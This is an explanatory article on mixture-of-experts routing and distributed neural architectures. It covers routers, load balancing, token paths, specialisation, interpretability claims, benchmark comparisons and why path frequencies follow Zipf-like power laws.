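# Token paths and specialised modules in networks with learned routing, and whether they make models easier to interpret

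## What are modules, routers and token paths?

A neural network with learned routing sends different inputs through different parts of itself. Most such networks are mixture-of-experts (MoE) language models, though the same design works on images. A small classifier, called the router, uses the network's current representation of a piece of the input to select the parts that will process it. Researchers can record these selections to trace the sequence of parts that a given word or image patch went through. An ordinary network has no such sequence to record because every input passes through every parameter. Some researchers therefore hope that routing will make models easier to understand.

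### Tokens, hidden states and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes Trinity Large, a model whose vocabulary has 200,000 entries and whose tokenizer cuts the number 1234567 into the tokens 1, 234 and 567. An image model cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token.

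The network represents each token as a list of numbers, the token's hidden state. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two models in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the list has 7,168 entries, and 61 layers update it one after another. In the standard design, each layer computes something from the hidden state and adds the result to it. The running sum across the layers is called the residual stream. (DeepSeek-V4 has a more elaborate version, with four parallel streams that mix between layers.) Because layers add to the hidden state rather than replace it, the state tends to change gradually, so two neighbouring routers usually receive similar inputs.

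A layer of a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, contains two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. It computes a query for each token, and a key and a value for that token and the ones before it. The better a query matches a key, the more the corresponding value contributes to the token's hidden state. A pronoun's hidden state can, for example, receive information about the noun it refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) block works on each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. A module can be an attention block, an MLP or a whole layer, as long as it has its own parameters. In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters.

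### From vowels to trillion-parameter models

The alternative to a dense model is conditional computation, in which the input determines which parameters act on it. Its best-known ancestor is a small speech experiment in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991). They trained four or eight tiny "expert" networks together with a gating network that gave each expert a share of responsibility for each case. The task was to distinguish four vowels using two resonant frequencies of the speaker's voice, and each expert could only draw a straight line through the two-dimensional plot of the data.

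The experts divided the work because of how they were scored. If the training error measures a blend of all the experts' outputs, each expert learns to correct the error the others leave, so many experts end up involved in every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead compared each expert's own output with the right answer, so an expert that did better than the weighted average gained responsibility for that case. In the run they plot, one expert learned to separate one pair of similar vowels, while two others shared the second pair. The mixtures reached the same accuracy as ordinary networks of similar size in about half as many passes through the data (1,124 and 1,083 against 2,209 and 2,435). In every run, only two or three experts stayed in use.

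The 1991 work aimed to stop subtasks from interfering with each other. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) wanted to add parameters without adding computation. A network's capacity to absorb information depends on its number of parameters, but in a dense model each extra parameter adds computation for every token. They placed a layer of up to thousands of experts between the layers of a recurrent language model (a design older than the transformer) and ran only a few experts per token. Their model with 4,096 experts had 24% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word) than a baseline that used roughly the same computation.

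*Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) simplified the scheme for transformers by replacing a single MLP with many parallel ones, called experts, and sending each token to one of them. Current MoE models mostly keep that arrangement but send each token to several experts. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* activates 4 of its 128 experts and about 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 routed experts per layer, with 6 active per token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. It uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token.

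### The router and its formula

Let x be a token's hidden state and N the number of experts in the layer. The router is usually one matrix W with N rows, and multiplying W by x gives one score per expert. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

p = softmax(Wx), that is, pᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

Under top-k routing the k experts with the largest pᵢ process the token. If Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the layer's output is the weighted sum over those k experts only:

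y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax converts these to weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With k = 2, the layer computes 0.64 E₁(x) + 0.24 E₂(x), adds that to the residual stream, and doesn't run the other two experts.

The weights pᵢ blend the experts' outputs and also make it possible to train the router. Gradients cannot pass through the selection of the top k experts, because it is an all-or-nothing step. But pᵢ multiplies the expert's output, so training can adjust W to raise pᵢ where that output reduced the prediction error and lower it where it didn't. The router is given no labels for which tokens are verbs or names, so its grouping of tokens comes from the prediction task and the balancing terms described below.

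Routing varies between models. Trinity Large scores each expert separately with a sigmoid and rescales the scores of the selected experts to add up to one. In its first three MoE layers, DeepSeek-V4 uses a fixed hash function instead of a learned router. The function assigns experts according to the token's identity in the vocabulary, so the routes through those layers carry no information beyond which token it was.

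### Load balancing

Unless training discourages it, routers tend to send most inputs to the same few experts, which wastes the other experts' parameters. Shazeer and colleagues observed this and explained that the favoured experts get more training, so they improve faster and the router picks them even more often.

The usual remedy is an extra term in the training loss. In the form that Fedus and colleagues use, with fᵢ for the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert i, Pᵢ for the average probability that the router gives expert i over the batch, and α for a small constant, it is

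balancing loss = α · N · Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

If four experts are used equally, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/4 and the loss is α. If all tokens go to one expert with probability near one, the loss is close to 4α. The fractions fᵢ are counts, so no gradient passes through them, but they act as weights on the Pᵢ, so training pushes an expert's probability down harder the more tokens it already receives. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without disturbing the main objective.

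Many recent models instead rely mainly on a per-expert bias, a method introduced in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). The router adds each expert's bias to its score when picking the top k experts, but not when weighting their outputs. After each training step, the training program slightly raises the bias of underused experts and lowers that of overused ones. DeepSeek-V4 combines this with a very weak balancing loss within each sequence.

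Collapse remains a practical problem. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports that in early runs of Trinity Large, some experts stopped receiving tokens and the model stopped improving. Sirovatka and colleagues suspected the cause was the fixed size of the bias steps, which makes the bias oscillate around its ideal value without settling. They switched to steps that shrink as the load evens out. The later run was stable, but they had introduced five other stabilising measures at the same time, so it's hard to say how much the new steps contributed.

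Balancing can make routes harder to interpret. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the balancing loss is meant both to prevent collapse and to spread work evenly over the hardware, and that these aims can conflict because the best division of labour for the model may be uneven. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, likewise warn that enforced balance can degrade specialisation. A token may therefore go to an expert partly because of what the token is and partly because that expert was receiving too few tokens during training.

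### Paths and ribbons

A path is the list of modules that a token visits, one per step. In a four-layer model, a token's path might be [3, 7, 7, 12], meaning expert 3 in the first layer, expert 7 in the second, and so on. (Expert 7 in the second layer and expert 7 in the third are different modules.) When k is greater than one, the token visits several modules per step. Cowsik, He and Gromov (2025), in *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures*, call the resulting list of k-tuples a ribbon. An example with k = 2 is [(3, 9), (7, 2), (7, 11), (12, 4)]. They need this general notion because a token can visit modules in any order in their networks, but the notion also applies to MoE models. A ribbon with k modules at each of s steps contains kˢ paths, so the example above contains 2⁴ = 16.

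Ribbons are awkward to count, so analysts often use paths instead. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues, 2026) trains models that use four or six experts per token, but records only the top-scoring expert in each layer when studying paths. This gives every token exactly one path but ignores the other experts that shaped the output.

With 16 experts in each of 24 layers, there are 16²⁴ possible paths, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Gu and colleagues compare this with the roughly 10¹³ tokens in a typical large training run. Even if no two tokens shared a path, the run would cover about one path in 8 quadrillion. There are even more possible ribbons, because 4 experts can be chosen from 16 in 1,820 ways, which gives about 10⁷⁸ combinations over 24 layers.

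If routers picked experts uniformly at random, we would not expect any two of 10¹³ tokens to share a full path. A recurring path is therefore a sign of some structure, but very little structure is needed to produce one. The same word in similar sentences has similar hidden states, and even a router with arbitrary fixed weights will tend to send similar hidden states to the same experts.

A rank-frequency distribution shows how unevenly tokens spread over paths. It ranks the paths from most to least common and gives the frequency at each rank. The distribution is a power law if frequency is proportional to rank raised to a fixed negative power. The table gives an invented example with one million tokens and an exponent of −1, so the path at rank r carries 1/r as many tokens as the top path. For comparison, the last column shows a distribution without a heavy tail, in which each path carries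 half as many tokens as the one before.

| Rank of path | Tokens on it (power law) | Tokens on all paths up to this rank (power law) | Tokens on it (halving) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 293,000 | about 980 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 519,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 749,000 | 0 |

Under the power law, a path's frequency falls tenfold with each tenfold rise in rank, which gives a straight line with slope −1 when both axes are logarithmic. The 100 most common paths carry half of the tokens. The "heavy tail" is the quarter of tokens on paths beyond rank 1,000, out of about 12,400 paths. Studying only the top few paths therefore misses most of the variety, even though those paths carry much of the traffic.

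### Specialisation

A module, a group of modules or a path is specialised to the extent that the tokens it processes share a property. For example, one of the paths that Gu and colleagues display handles mainly verbs of speech such as "said" and "explained". One can measure this specialisation by the share of the path's tokens that are speech verbs, or by the share of all speech verbs that take the path. A path could score 95% on the first measure and only 2% on the second.

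An expert is monosemantic if it responds to one recognisable concept, for example by processing only speech verbs. It is polysemantic if it processes several kinds of token with no evident connection, such as speech verbs, closing brackets and the names of months. A polysemantic expert may still be highly specialised in the statistical sense, because its mix of tokens can differ sharply from that of the text as a whole.

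### What "interpretable" can mean

Cowsik and colleagues list among their main findings that paths and routing decisions are "often human-interpretable". That can mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence. In a large model, one of them can easily be true without the others. This could hardly happen in the 1991 vowel network, because a person can see on one plot which vowels an expert handles, and the expert's line is itself the decision.

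The weakest claim, a naming claim, is that a person can say what the tokens on a route have in common. A researcher can test this by collecting the tokens and looking for what they share or, better, by asking the person to predict where new tokens will go. Correct predictions aren't enough, because under hash routing anyone with the hash table can predict every route perfectly, even though the tokens that share an expert may have nothing in common that a person could name.

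A stronger, causal claim is that the route contributes to what the model does. A path taken mostly by speech verbs could satisfy the naming claim and still have little effect on the output, if its experts compute much the same thing as their neighbours, or if attention and the shared expert account for most of the output. The natural test is to route the tokens to other experts and check whether the output changes, and whether the change fits the name.

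The comparative claim is that a model with learned routing is easier to understand than a dense model of similar ability. Establishing this requires applying the same test to both models, however clear the routed model's paths are. This claim also leaves the most to explain, because a route identifies the experts that ran but not what they computed, and each routed expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro is itself an MLP with 3,072 intermediate units.

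## How can a network let each token choose its own sequence of modules?

In an MoE model, every token goes through the layers in a fixed order that the routers can't change, and through the same attention block within each layer. Cowsik and colleagues dropped these constraints in a 2025 design that they call a distributed neural architecture (DNA). A DNA is a pool of modules, and at each step a router can send a token to any of them, including one that the token has already visited.

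Their original motive was efficiency. Earlier work on removing layers from trained language models had found that the deeper layers contribute surprisingly little on simple benchmarks, although they matter more on harder ones. A network that could learn when to use a given layer might waste less computation. They also wanted to make the network easier to interpret, and they describe their results there as a "proof-of-principle".

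### A pool of modules and one router per step

The simplest of their networks classifies photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. It has a pool of 18 modules, each of them a complete transformer block with its own attention and MLP. A photograph enters as 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and the network then works as follows:

1. A fixed transformer block processes all 196 patches. Cowsik and colleagues call such unrouted blocks the backbone.
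2. The router for step 1 works like an MoE router, with one row of its matrix per module, and sends each patch to the module with the highest probability.
3. Each module runs on the patches it has received, and the network puts the updated patches back in their original positions.
4. The router for step 2 does the same with its own matrix. After 11 routed steps, the network averages the hidden states of all patches and classifies the image from that average.

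This design uses top-1 routing, meaning each token goes to one module per step. In the top-2 versions, each token goes to two modules per step and the network combines their outputs. The number of routers limits how many steps a token can take, and therefore how much computation it can use. Some versions also have identity modules, which let a token skip a step.

Each router belongs to a step, not a module. Router 5 handles every token at step 5, wherever the token was at step 4, and its only information about the token's earlier route is what earlier modules left in the hidden state. Cowsik and colleagues think it would be more natural to give each module its own router, which would choose where tokens go after leaving that module. They used one router per step because having one per module is hard to implement, especially when k is greater than one.

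The routers are tiny. Each hidden state has 384 numbers, so each router has 18 × 384 = 6,912 weights, and the 11 routers together have only about 76,000 of the network's 34 million parameters. The network's ability to compute therefore comes almost entirely from its modules.

The networks have a backbone, meaning that the first one or two blocks process every token, because they learned much better that way. A plausible reason is that a router at the very start would have to sort tokens before any attention block had given them context, but Cowsik and colleagues present the choice as purely empirical.

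They also left out load balancing to see what structure the task produces by itself. A DNA's routes are therefore better evidence of that structure than the routes of most MoE models, which partly reflect the balancing.

Several familiar designs are special cases of a DNA. If router 1 always picks module 1, router 2 always picks module 2 and so on, the network is an ordinary dense transformer. If every router always picks the same module, the network applies one block over and over. Training could have arrived at either, but it produced a mixture of such patterns.

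### The update rule

Let h⁽ˢ⁾ be a token's hidden state at step s, ρᵢ the probability that the router gives to module i, and Mᵢ(h⁽ˢ⁾) that module's output for the token. The next hidden state is

h⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾ = h⁽ˢ⁾ + Σ ρᵢ (Mᵢ(h⁽ˢ⁾) − h⁽ˢ⁾)

where the sum runs over the one or two selected modules. As in an MoE model, the factor ρᵢ makes it possible to train the router.

The rule subtracts h because each module is a transformer block with a residual connection inside it, so its output is already the old hidden state plus some change, Mᵢ(h) = h + fᵢ(h). Subtracting h leaves only the change fᵢ(h), which the rule adds to the running state in proportion to ρᵢ. Without the subtraction, the rule would add a second copy of the old state at every step. With a single selected module and ρ at 0.5, the old state would grow by a factor of 1.5 per step, or about 7,500 over 22 steps. Since each block normalises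 its input before computing anything, the changes would not grow along with the state, and later modules would have almost no effect.

The table follows one token through three steps of an invented top-1 network, with a hidden state of only two numbers.

| Step | Module | ρ | State before | Module's output | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.7 | (1.0, 0.0) | (1.0, 1.0) | (1.0, 0.7) |
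| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | (1.0, 0.7) | (0.6, 1.1) | (0.8, 0.9) |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | (0.8, 0.9) | (1.8, 0.9) | (1.7, 0.9) |

At step 1, module 2 returns (1.0, 1.0), which differs from the old state by (0.0, 1.0). Adding 0.7 of that difference to the old state gives the new state, (1.0, 0.7). The token's path is [2, 4, 2], so it returns to module 2 at step 3. The module applies the same weights as before but makes a different change, because the token now arrives with a different hidden state and possibly alongside different tokens.

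For top-1 routing, the rule is equivalent to a weighted average, (1 − ρ) times the old state plus ρ times the module's output. The output replaces the old state almost entirely when ρ is near one, while the token nearly skips the step when ρ is low. The path lists both kinds of visit the same way. With 18 modules, the winning probability ρ could in principle be as low as 1/18, or about 6%, and that visit would look the same in the path as one with a ρ of 0.95.

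### What routing does to attention

Routing tokens to different MLPs is straightforward, but routing them to different attention modules is harder because attention has to move information between tokens. In a DNA, an attention module computes queries, keys and values only for the tokens it receives at that step, so a token can take in information only from tokens sent to the same module.

Suppose that, at some step in processing the sentence "The river bank flooded", the router sends "river" and "bank" to module 2, and "The" and "flooded" to module 4. The hidden state of "bank" can now receive information from "river", which would help to establish that this is not a financial bank. But "flooded" cannot receive information from "bank" until a later step sends both to the same module.

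This makes attention sparse, meaning that most pairs of tokens don't interact at a given step. It also saves computation. Attention compares 196² = 38,416 pairs when all 196 patches are in one module, but only 4 × 49² = 9,604 when they are split evenly over four. Sparse attention often uses a fixed pattern, such as letting each token attend only to its near neighbours. In a DNA, the routers' selections determine the pattern, so it changes with the content of the input.

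This makes the routes more informative than in an MoE model, where every token can attend to every earlier token in every attention block. The routes in a DNA show which tokens could not have exchanged information directly at a given step. They don't show how much information passed between the tokens that could, which depends on the attention weights. Causal experiments also become harder to interpret, because moving one token to a different module may change which tokens the others in the old and new modules can attend to. The effect of the move then isn't confined to the token's own computation.

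The scheme works for generating text because each routing decision depends only on a token's own hidden state, which in a language model contains information from that token and earlier ones. Cowsik and colleagues contrast this with Mixture-of-Depths, an earlier method for letting tokens skip blocks, whose routing is not fully causal in this sense.

### Earlier networks that learned their connections

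Cowsik and colleagues trace the idea of a network as a collection of specialised, interacting parts to Marvin Minsky's book *Society of Mind* (1986). They also compare DNAs with neural architecture search, in which a program looks for the best arrangement of modules. The classic form of that search needs many complete training runs and produces one arrangement for all inputs. A DNA learns its connections and modules in one training run, and the connections still vary from token to token afterwards.

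In *Neural Attentive Circuits* (2022), Weiss, Rahaman and colleagues trained modules and their connections together. They gave each module two vectors, a "code" that adjusts its computation and a "signature" that determines which other modules it communicates with. Two modules can exchange messages with probability exp(−d/ε), where d is one minus the cosine similarity of their signatures and ε is a constant that sets how fast the probability falls as d grows. Modules with identical signatures are always connected. With ε at 0.5, modules whose signatures are at right angles connect about 14% of the time.

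In the basic version, the signatures are learned parameters, so the same connection probabilities apply to every input. Weiss and colleagues also built a version that computes the signatures from the input. They tested it by having the network decide whether a sentence such as "There is a cat outdoors in the right image" is true of a pair of pictures. The sentence determined the connections, and the connected network then processed the pictures. Sentences that called for similar kinds of reasoning produced similar connection patterns.

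The basic version also collapsed during training, in roughly the opposite way to MoE models. All the signatures converged to the same value, which connected every module to every other and removed the sparsity. Weiss and colleagues prevented this with an extra training term that rewards a chosen type of graph, for example one with a few well-connected hubs. The resulting connection pattern therefore reflects their choice of graph as well as the task. A DNA has no such term. It can also send two patches of the same photograph along different routes, while a Neural Attentive Circuit has at most one connection pattern per input.

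### How well the networks perform

For images, Cowsik and colleagues compared their networks with ViT-Small, a dense vision transformer with 12 layers. The top-1 DNA has one backbone block and 11 routed steps, so each patch passes through 12 blocks, as in ViT-Small. They trained every model for 300 passes through the data, tried several learning rates and weight-decay settings, and reported each model's best run.

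The dense baseline for language used the 24-layer design of GPT-2 Medium, which OpenAI published in 2019. The baseline and the DNAs were trained on about 21 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Both DNAs have two backbone blocks, with 22 routed steps in the top-1 DNA and 24 in the top-2 DNA.

The table lists the results alongside the sizes. The "Active" column gives the number of parameters that a token passes through. Because a token can visit the same module more than once, the next column counts each repeated module only once.

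| Model | Modules in pool | Total parameters | Active | Active, repeats counted once | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Images (accuracy, higher is better)* | | | | | |
| Dense ViT-Small | none | 22M | 22M | 22M | 79.8% |
| Top-1 DNA | 18 | 34M | 22M | 17M | 79.1% |
| Top-2 DNA, trained to skip 25% | 24 | 18M | 18M | 15M | 78.8% |
| *Language (validation loss, lower is better)* | | | | | |
| Dense GPT-2 Medium | none | 406M | 406M | 406M | 2.720 |
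| Top-1 DNA | 36 | 583M | 406M | 242M | 2.754 |
| Top-2 DNA | 72 | 603M | 433M | 266M | 2.674 |

On images, both DNAs fell short of the dense network's accuracy by about a point or less. The top-1 DNA did slightly worse despite having 50% more parameters, so the extra capacity brought no visible benefit. The top-2 DNA is arguably the better result, since it was one point less accurate but used fewer parameters and less computation.

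For the language models, the losses correspond to perplexities of about 15.2 for the dense model, 15.7 for the top-1 DNA and 14.5 for the top-2 DNA. A perplexity of 15 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the top-1 DNA scored 28.7%, also clearly behind the dense model's 33.8%, while the top-2 DNA scored 34.0%. Across the six accuracy benchmarks, the difference between the top-2 DNA and the dense model exceeded the standard error only on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation (41.8% against 40.5%).

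Cowsik and colleagues describe the DNAs as "competitive" with dense models, and the figures support that. It is less clear that routing made the top-2 language model better, because that model has almost 50% more parameters in total than the dense one and uses 7% more per token. Either difference could account for a small improvement in loss. The comparison also leaves out the most relevant baseline, an MoE model of the same size trained on the same data, which is needed to show how much the freedom to visit modules in any order adds beyond the benefit of having more parameters.

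### The connections that training produced

The trained image networks send nearly all patches to the same modules in the early steps, and the routes spread out towards the output. In the top-1 image network, the choice of modules before the sixth router hardly depends on the input. The first few entries of a patch's path therefore contain almost no information about the patch, and most of the information is in the second half.

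To measure this spread, Cowsik and colleagues define an "effective top-k" for each step. If cᵢ is the number of tokens that module i receives at that step, then

effective top-k = (Σ cᵢ²)^1.5 / Σ cᵢ³

This equals 1 when all tokens go to a single module, and it rises as the tokens spread out. When n modules get equal shares, it equals √n, although the name suggests it would be n. Squaring the value therefore gives the number of equally used modules that would produce it. The table shows this for 100 tokens and four modules.

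| Tokens at each module | Effective top-k | Its square |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 70, 10, 10, 10 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 50, 50, 0, 0 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 2 | 4 |

The measure mostly reflects the busiest modules. In the second row, thirty of the hundred tokens go elsewhere, yet the value barely rises above 1. So the value at a step can be low even when a fair number of tokens take unusual routes. In a top-2 network the lowest possible value is about 1.41, because tokens that all take the same route still fill two modules equally.

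The effective top-k ranges from about 1 to about 2.5 in the image networks and reaches roughly 3 in the language networks. Squaring the two highest values gives the equivalent of about six and nine equally used modules at the most varied steps, out of pools of 18 to 72.

The language networks do not show the dense beginning seen in the image networks. The top-1 and top-2 versions differ in the early steps, and both follow a different trend from the image networks afterwards. In the top-1 version, even the first router separates tokens by kind, for example by sending punctuation and word pieces to different modules.

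The image and language networks differ in their backbones as well as their data, so either could explain this. All the image networks have one backbone block, and the language networks without a dense beginning have two. Cowsik and colleagues also trained a language network with one backbone block to skip 30% of its computation, and it routes most tokens alike in the first few steps. A network may need about two blocks that process every token, and if the backbone has only one, training may build the rest out of routed modules. The pressure to skip computation could also explain this network's routing, since it differs from the other language networks in that respect too. Separating these explanations would require language networks that differ only in the number of backbone blocks.

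Routing did not collapse, even without load balancing. Some modules received many more tokens than others, but few received none. Shazeer and colleagues had found that routing in early MoE layers did collapse without load balancing. Cowsik and colleagues suggest that their networks avoided this because they are not very sparse, with only 18 to 72 modules in the pool. The shared pool may also help, since a module that one router rarely selects can still get tokens, and therefore training, from the routers at other steps.

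*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) divides the neurons of a standard network into modules and makes the modules compete for inputs by adding two training objectives. One concentrates each input on a few modules, and the other pushes different inputs towards different modules. The resulting modules respond to particular classes of input, and accuracy stays close to that of the unmodified network. Some of this specialisation comes from the added objectives, whereas the training objective of a DNA does not directly reward specialisation.

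Tokens in a DNA often return to modules they have already visited, although nothing in the training rewards this either. In the top-1 language network, a token passes through 406 million parameters, but only 242 million of them are distinct, so about 40% of its computation reuses weights. In the top-1 image network, the share is closer to a quarter. Cowsik and colleagues are unsure whether reuse helps, and they suspect that language DNAs would improve if training discouraged it.

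They also trained versions in which attention blocks and MLPs are separate modules, so that a router can choose either at any step. In both images and language, and with both top-1 and top-2 routing, tokens mostly went through attention modules in the early steps and MLPs in the later ones, instead of alternating between the two as in a usual transformer. This order would make sense if each token first needs information from the tokens around it and can then be processed separately.

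Separating the blocks had mixed effects on performance. It improved the top-1 language network's loss from 2.754 to 2.708, slightly better than the dense baseline, but worsened the top-2 version's from 2.674 to 2.688. On images, the top-1 network dropped from 79.1% to 76.4%, while the top-2 version reached 78.9%. The early preference for attention was therefore more consistent than any improvement in performance.

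### Cost and scale

The DNAs run more slowly and need more memory than the dense networks, even when they perform fewer operations. Graphics processors are fastest when they apply the same operation to large blocks of data whose size is known in advance. In a DNA, the number of tokens at each module changes with every batch and every step, and the program must recompute which tokens may attend to which for each module. In the worst case, it also has to store intermediate results for all modules at all steps during training. Larger batches would make better use of the hardware, but they lowered the accuracy of the image networks and made the language networks run out of memory.

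Cowsik and colleagues don't regard these costs as fundamental. They expect that restricting each module to a limited set of neighbours would reduce them and make training easier, since networks in which every module can reach every other are hard to train. But this would fix part of each route in advance, so the routes would reflect the designer's choices as well as what the network learned.

The networks are also very small by current standards. The largest has 603 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 2,600 times as many. It was trained on 21 billion tokens, about a five-hundredth of the roughly 10 trillion used in a typical large run. Cowsik and colleagues say their language models are far too small to absorb even this much of FineWeb-Edu, and that they can make no claims about reasoning at this scale. Even so, the top-1 image network allows 18¹¹ (about 64 trillion) paths,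 and the top-1 language network allows about 10³⁴.

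## Why do a few paths carry so many of the tokens?

Tokens in a DNA take only a tiny fraction of the trillions of possible paths, and they are spread very unevenly across those they take. Cowsik and colleagues ranked the paths of their top-1 language network by frequency and found that frequency falls with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.2. Path frequencies in untrained networks with random initial weights also followed a power law, with an exponent of about −1 for both images and text.

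So a heavy tail alone is not evidence that a network has learned anything. Training accounts for at most the change from −1 to −1.2, and even that assumes that whatever causes the tail in a random network still causes it after training. The change is larger than it sounds. The table shows how many tokens the most common paths would carry if there were a million paths.

| Most common paths | Share of tokens at −1 (untrained) | Share of tokens at −1.2 (trained) |
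|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 19% |
| 10 | 20% | 47% |
| 100 | 36% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 91% |

The figure of a million paths is only illustrative. Cowsik and colleagues show tokens from the path at rank 65,536, so the language network uses at least that many. With 65,536 paths, the top 100 would carry 44% of tokens at an exponent of −1 and 71% at −1.2. For images, they give an exponent only for the random network, so it is unclear how much training changed the image distribution.

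Cowsik and colleagues contrast the power law with dropout, a training method that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network, so that the resulting sub-networks are used equally often. But unlike dropout, even a router with random weights tends to send similar hidden states to the same module. A path's frequency then depends on how many tokens have hidden states of roughly the right kind, and this number varies widely in real data. For example, photographs contain many more patches of plain sky than of any particular trumpet.

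The initial weights probably matter too. All tokens would end up on nearly the same path if the weights shrank the differences between inputs at every step, while even near-identical tokens would take different paths if the weights amplified those differences. Cowsik and colleagues initialised their networks at the boundary between these two regimes, which physicists call criticality, and they think this is why random networks send near-identical patches along the same route. This would help explain why an untrained network has common and rare paths, but not why the exponent is close to −1.

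### Common words and unequal choices

For language, the imbalance may come from word frequencies, which follow a power law with an exponent of about −1. This is known as Zipf's law, although *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* (2010) traces the observation back to Auerbach in 1913. If every word had its own path, the path distribution would have the same exponent.

Word frequency can't be the general explanation, because the random image networks have the same exponent and image patches have no vocabulary. It isn't the whole explanation for language either. In the trained language network, some very common words appear on paths ranked as low as 32,768th, so one word uses many paths. Cowsik and colleagues suspect this is due to the words' context. Word frequencies probably still contribute to the tail in text, and one could measure how much by sampling every word equally often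 and ranking the paths again.

Another possible explanation is that small inequalities multiply along a path. Suppose a network has two modules and every token passes through ten routing steps. At each step it goes to module A with probability 0.7 and module B with probability 0.3, regardless of its earlier choices. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible paths. The most common path, ten visits to A, has a frequency of 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. That is almost 5,000 times the frequency of the rarest path, ten visits to B, which is 0.3¹⁰, or 0.0006%.

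The path frequencies are uneven, but they follow a roughly lognormal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve) rather than a power law. This is because the logarithm of a path's frequency is a sum of ten separate terms, one per step, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a bell curve. On logarithmic axes, the rank-frequency plot bends downwards, whereas a power law would give a straight line. In this example, the plot's slope is about −0.35 near the top, −1.7 in the middle and −3 further down.

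### A cause shared by all the choices

The weak point of that example is its assumption that the ten choices are independent. A patch of clear sky is unremarkable at every step, so it may well take the usual module every time, while an odd patch may repeatedly take an unusual one. *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* (Schwab, Nemenman and Mehta, 2013) and *Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2014) show that a shared influence of this sort tends to produce Zipf's law. Neither paper is about routing, but the argument applies if we treat the module choices as the observed data and some property of the token as the hidden variable behind them.

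Let P be the frequency of a path and E = −log P its surprise, which is high for rare paths. Under Zipf's law, a path's rank is proportional to 1/P, which equals e^E, so the number of paths with surprise between E and E + dE is proportional to e^E dE. Paths that are half as common are therefore twice as numerous. Each path carries a share e^(−E) of the tokens, so the total share is the same at every level of E. Aitchison and colleagues show that Zipf's law holds if and only if surprise is spread evenly over a wide range.

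Independent choices don't spread a token's surprise widely enough. In the 70/30 example, the total surprise over ten steps averages 6.1, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Over 100 steps the average would be 61, but the standard deviation would be only 3.9, because the ups and downs of separate steps largely cancel. A shared hidden variable pushes all the steps in the same direction, so they don't cancel, and the spread grows as fast as the average. Aitchison and colleagues point out that giving each observed variable its own independent hidden cause is not enough.

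One of their illustrations uses variables with two possible values, and it is easy to adapt to paths. Suppose each token has its own fixed probability of choosing module A, and that these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the population of tokens. A path that visits A exactly m times then has a frequency of

1 / (11 × the number of ten-step paths with m visits to A)

Each of the eleven possible values of m therefore accounts for one eleventh of the tokens. The table compares this case with the earlier one and with an exact Zipf's law over 1,024 paths.

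| Rank of path | Every token has the same 70/30 odds | Each token has its own odds | Exact Zipf's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 9.1% | 13% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.91% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.22% | 0.20% | 0.13% |
| 1,000 | 0.0032% | 0.036% | 0.013% |

If every token has the same odds, path frequency falls by a factor of 2.3 between ranks 1 and 10 and by a factor of 69 between ranks 100 and 1,000. If each token has its own odds, those factors are 10 and 5.6, much closer to Zipf's law, under which both would be 10. The match improves with more steps.

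Schwab and colleagues checked the mechanism in simulations of 200 two-valued variables that responded to a shared hidden variable with different strengths. The rank-frequency plot had a slope of −1.012 between ranks 100 and 1,000. When they added direct interactions between the variables, the slope was −1.011. In a simpler simulation with 100 variables, Zipf's law appeared whether the standard deviation of the hidden variable was 1 or 100, but not when it was 0.1. The hidden variable has to vary enough to matter, but nothing has to be set to a special value. This was their main point, because *Are biological systems poised at criticality?* had argued that Zipf's law is a signature of a system at a critical point, the boundary between two phases. (That sense of the word concerns the probabilities of a system's states. The critical initialisation of a DNA concerns how differences between inputs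 survive from step to step.)

For words, Aitchison and colleagues used part of speech as the hidden variable. There are many nouns, most of them rare, and few determiners, such as "the" and "this", most of them common. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law when all parts of speech are combined, but not within a single part of speech. Part of speech accounted for 58% of the variance in surprise.

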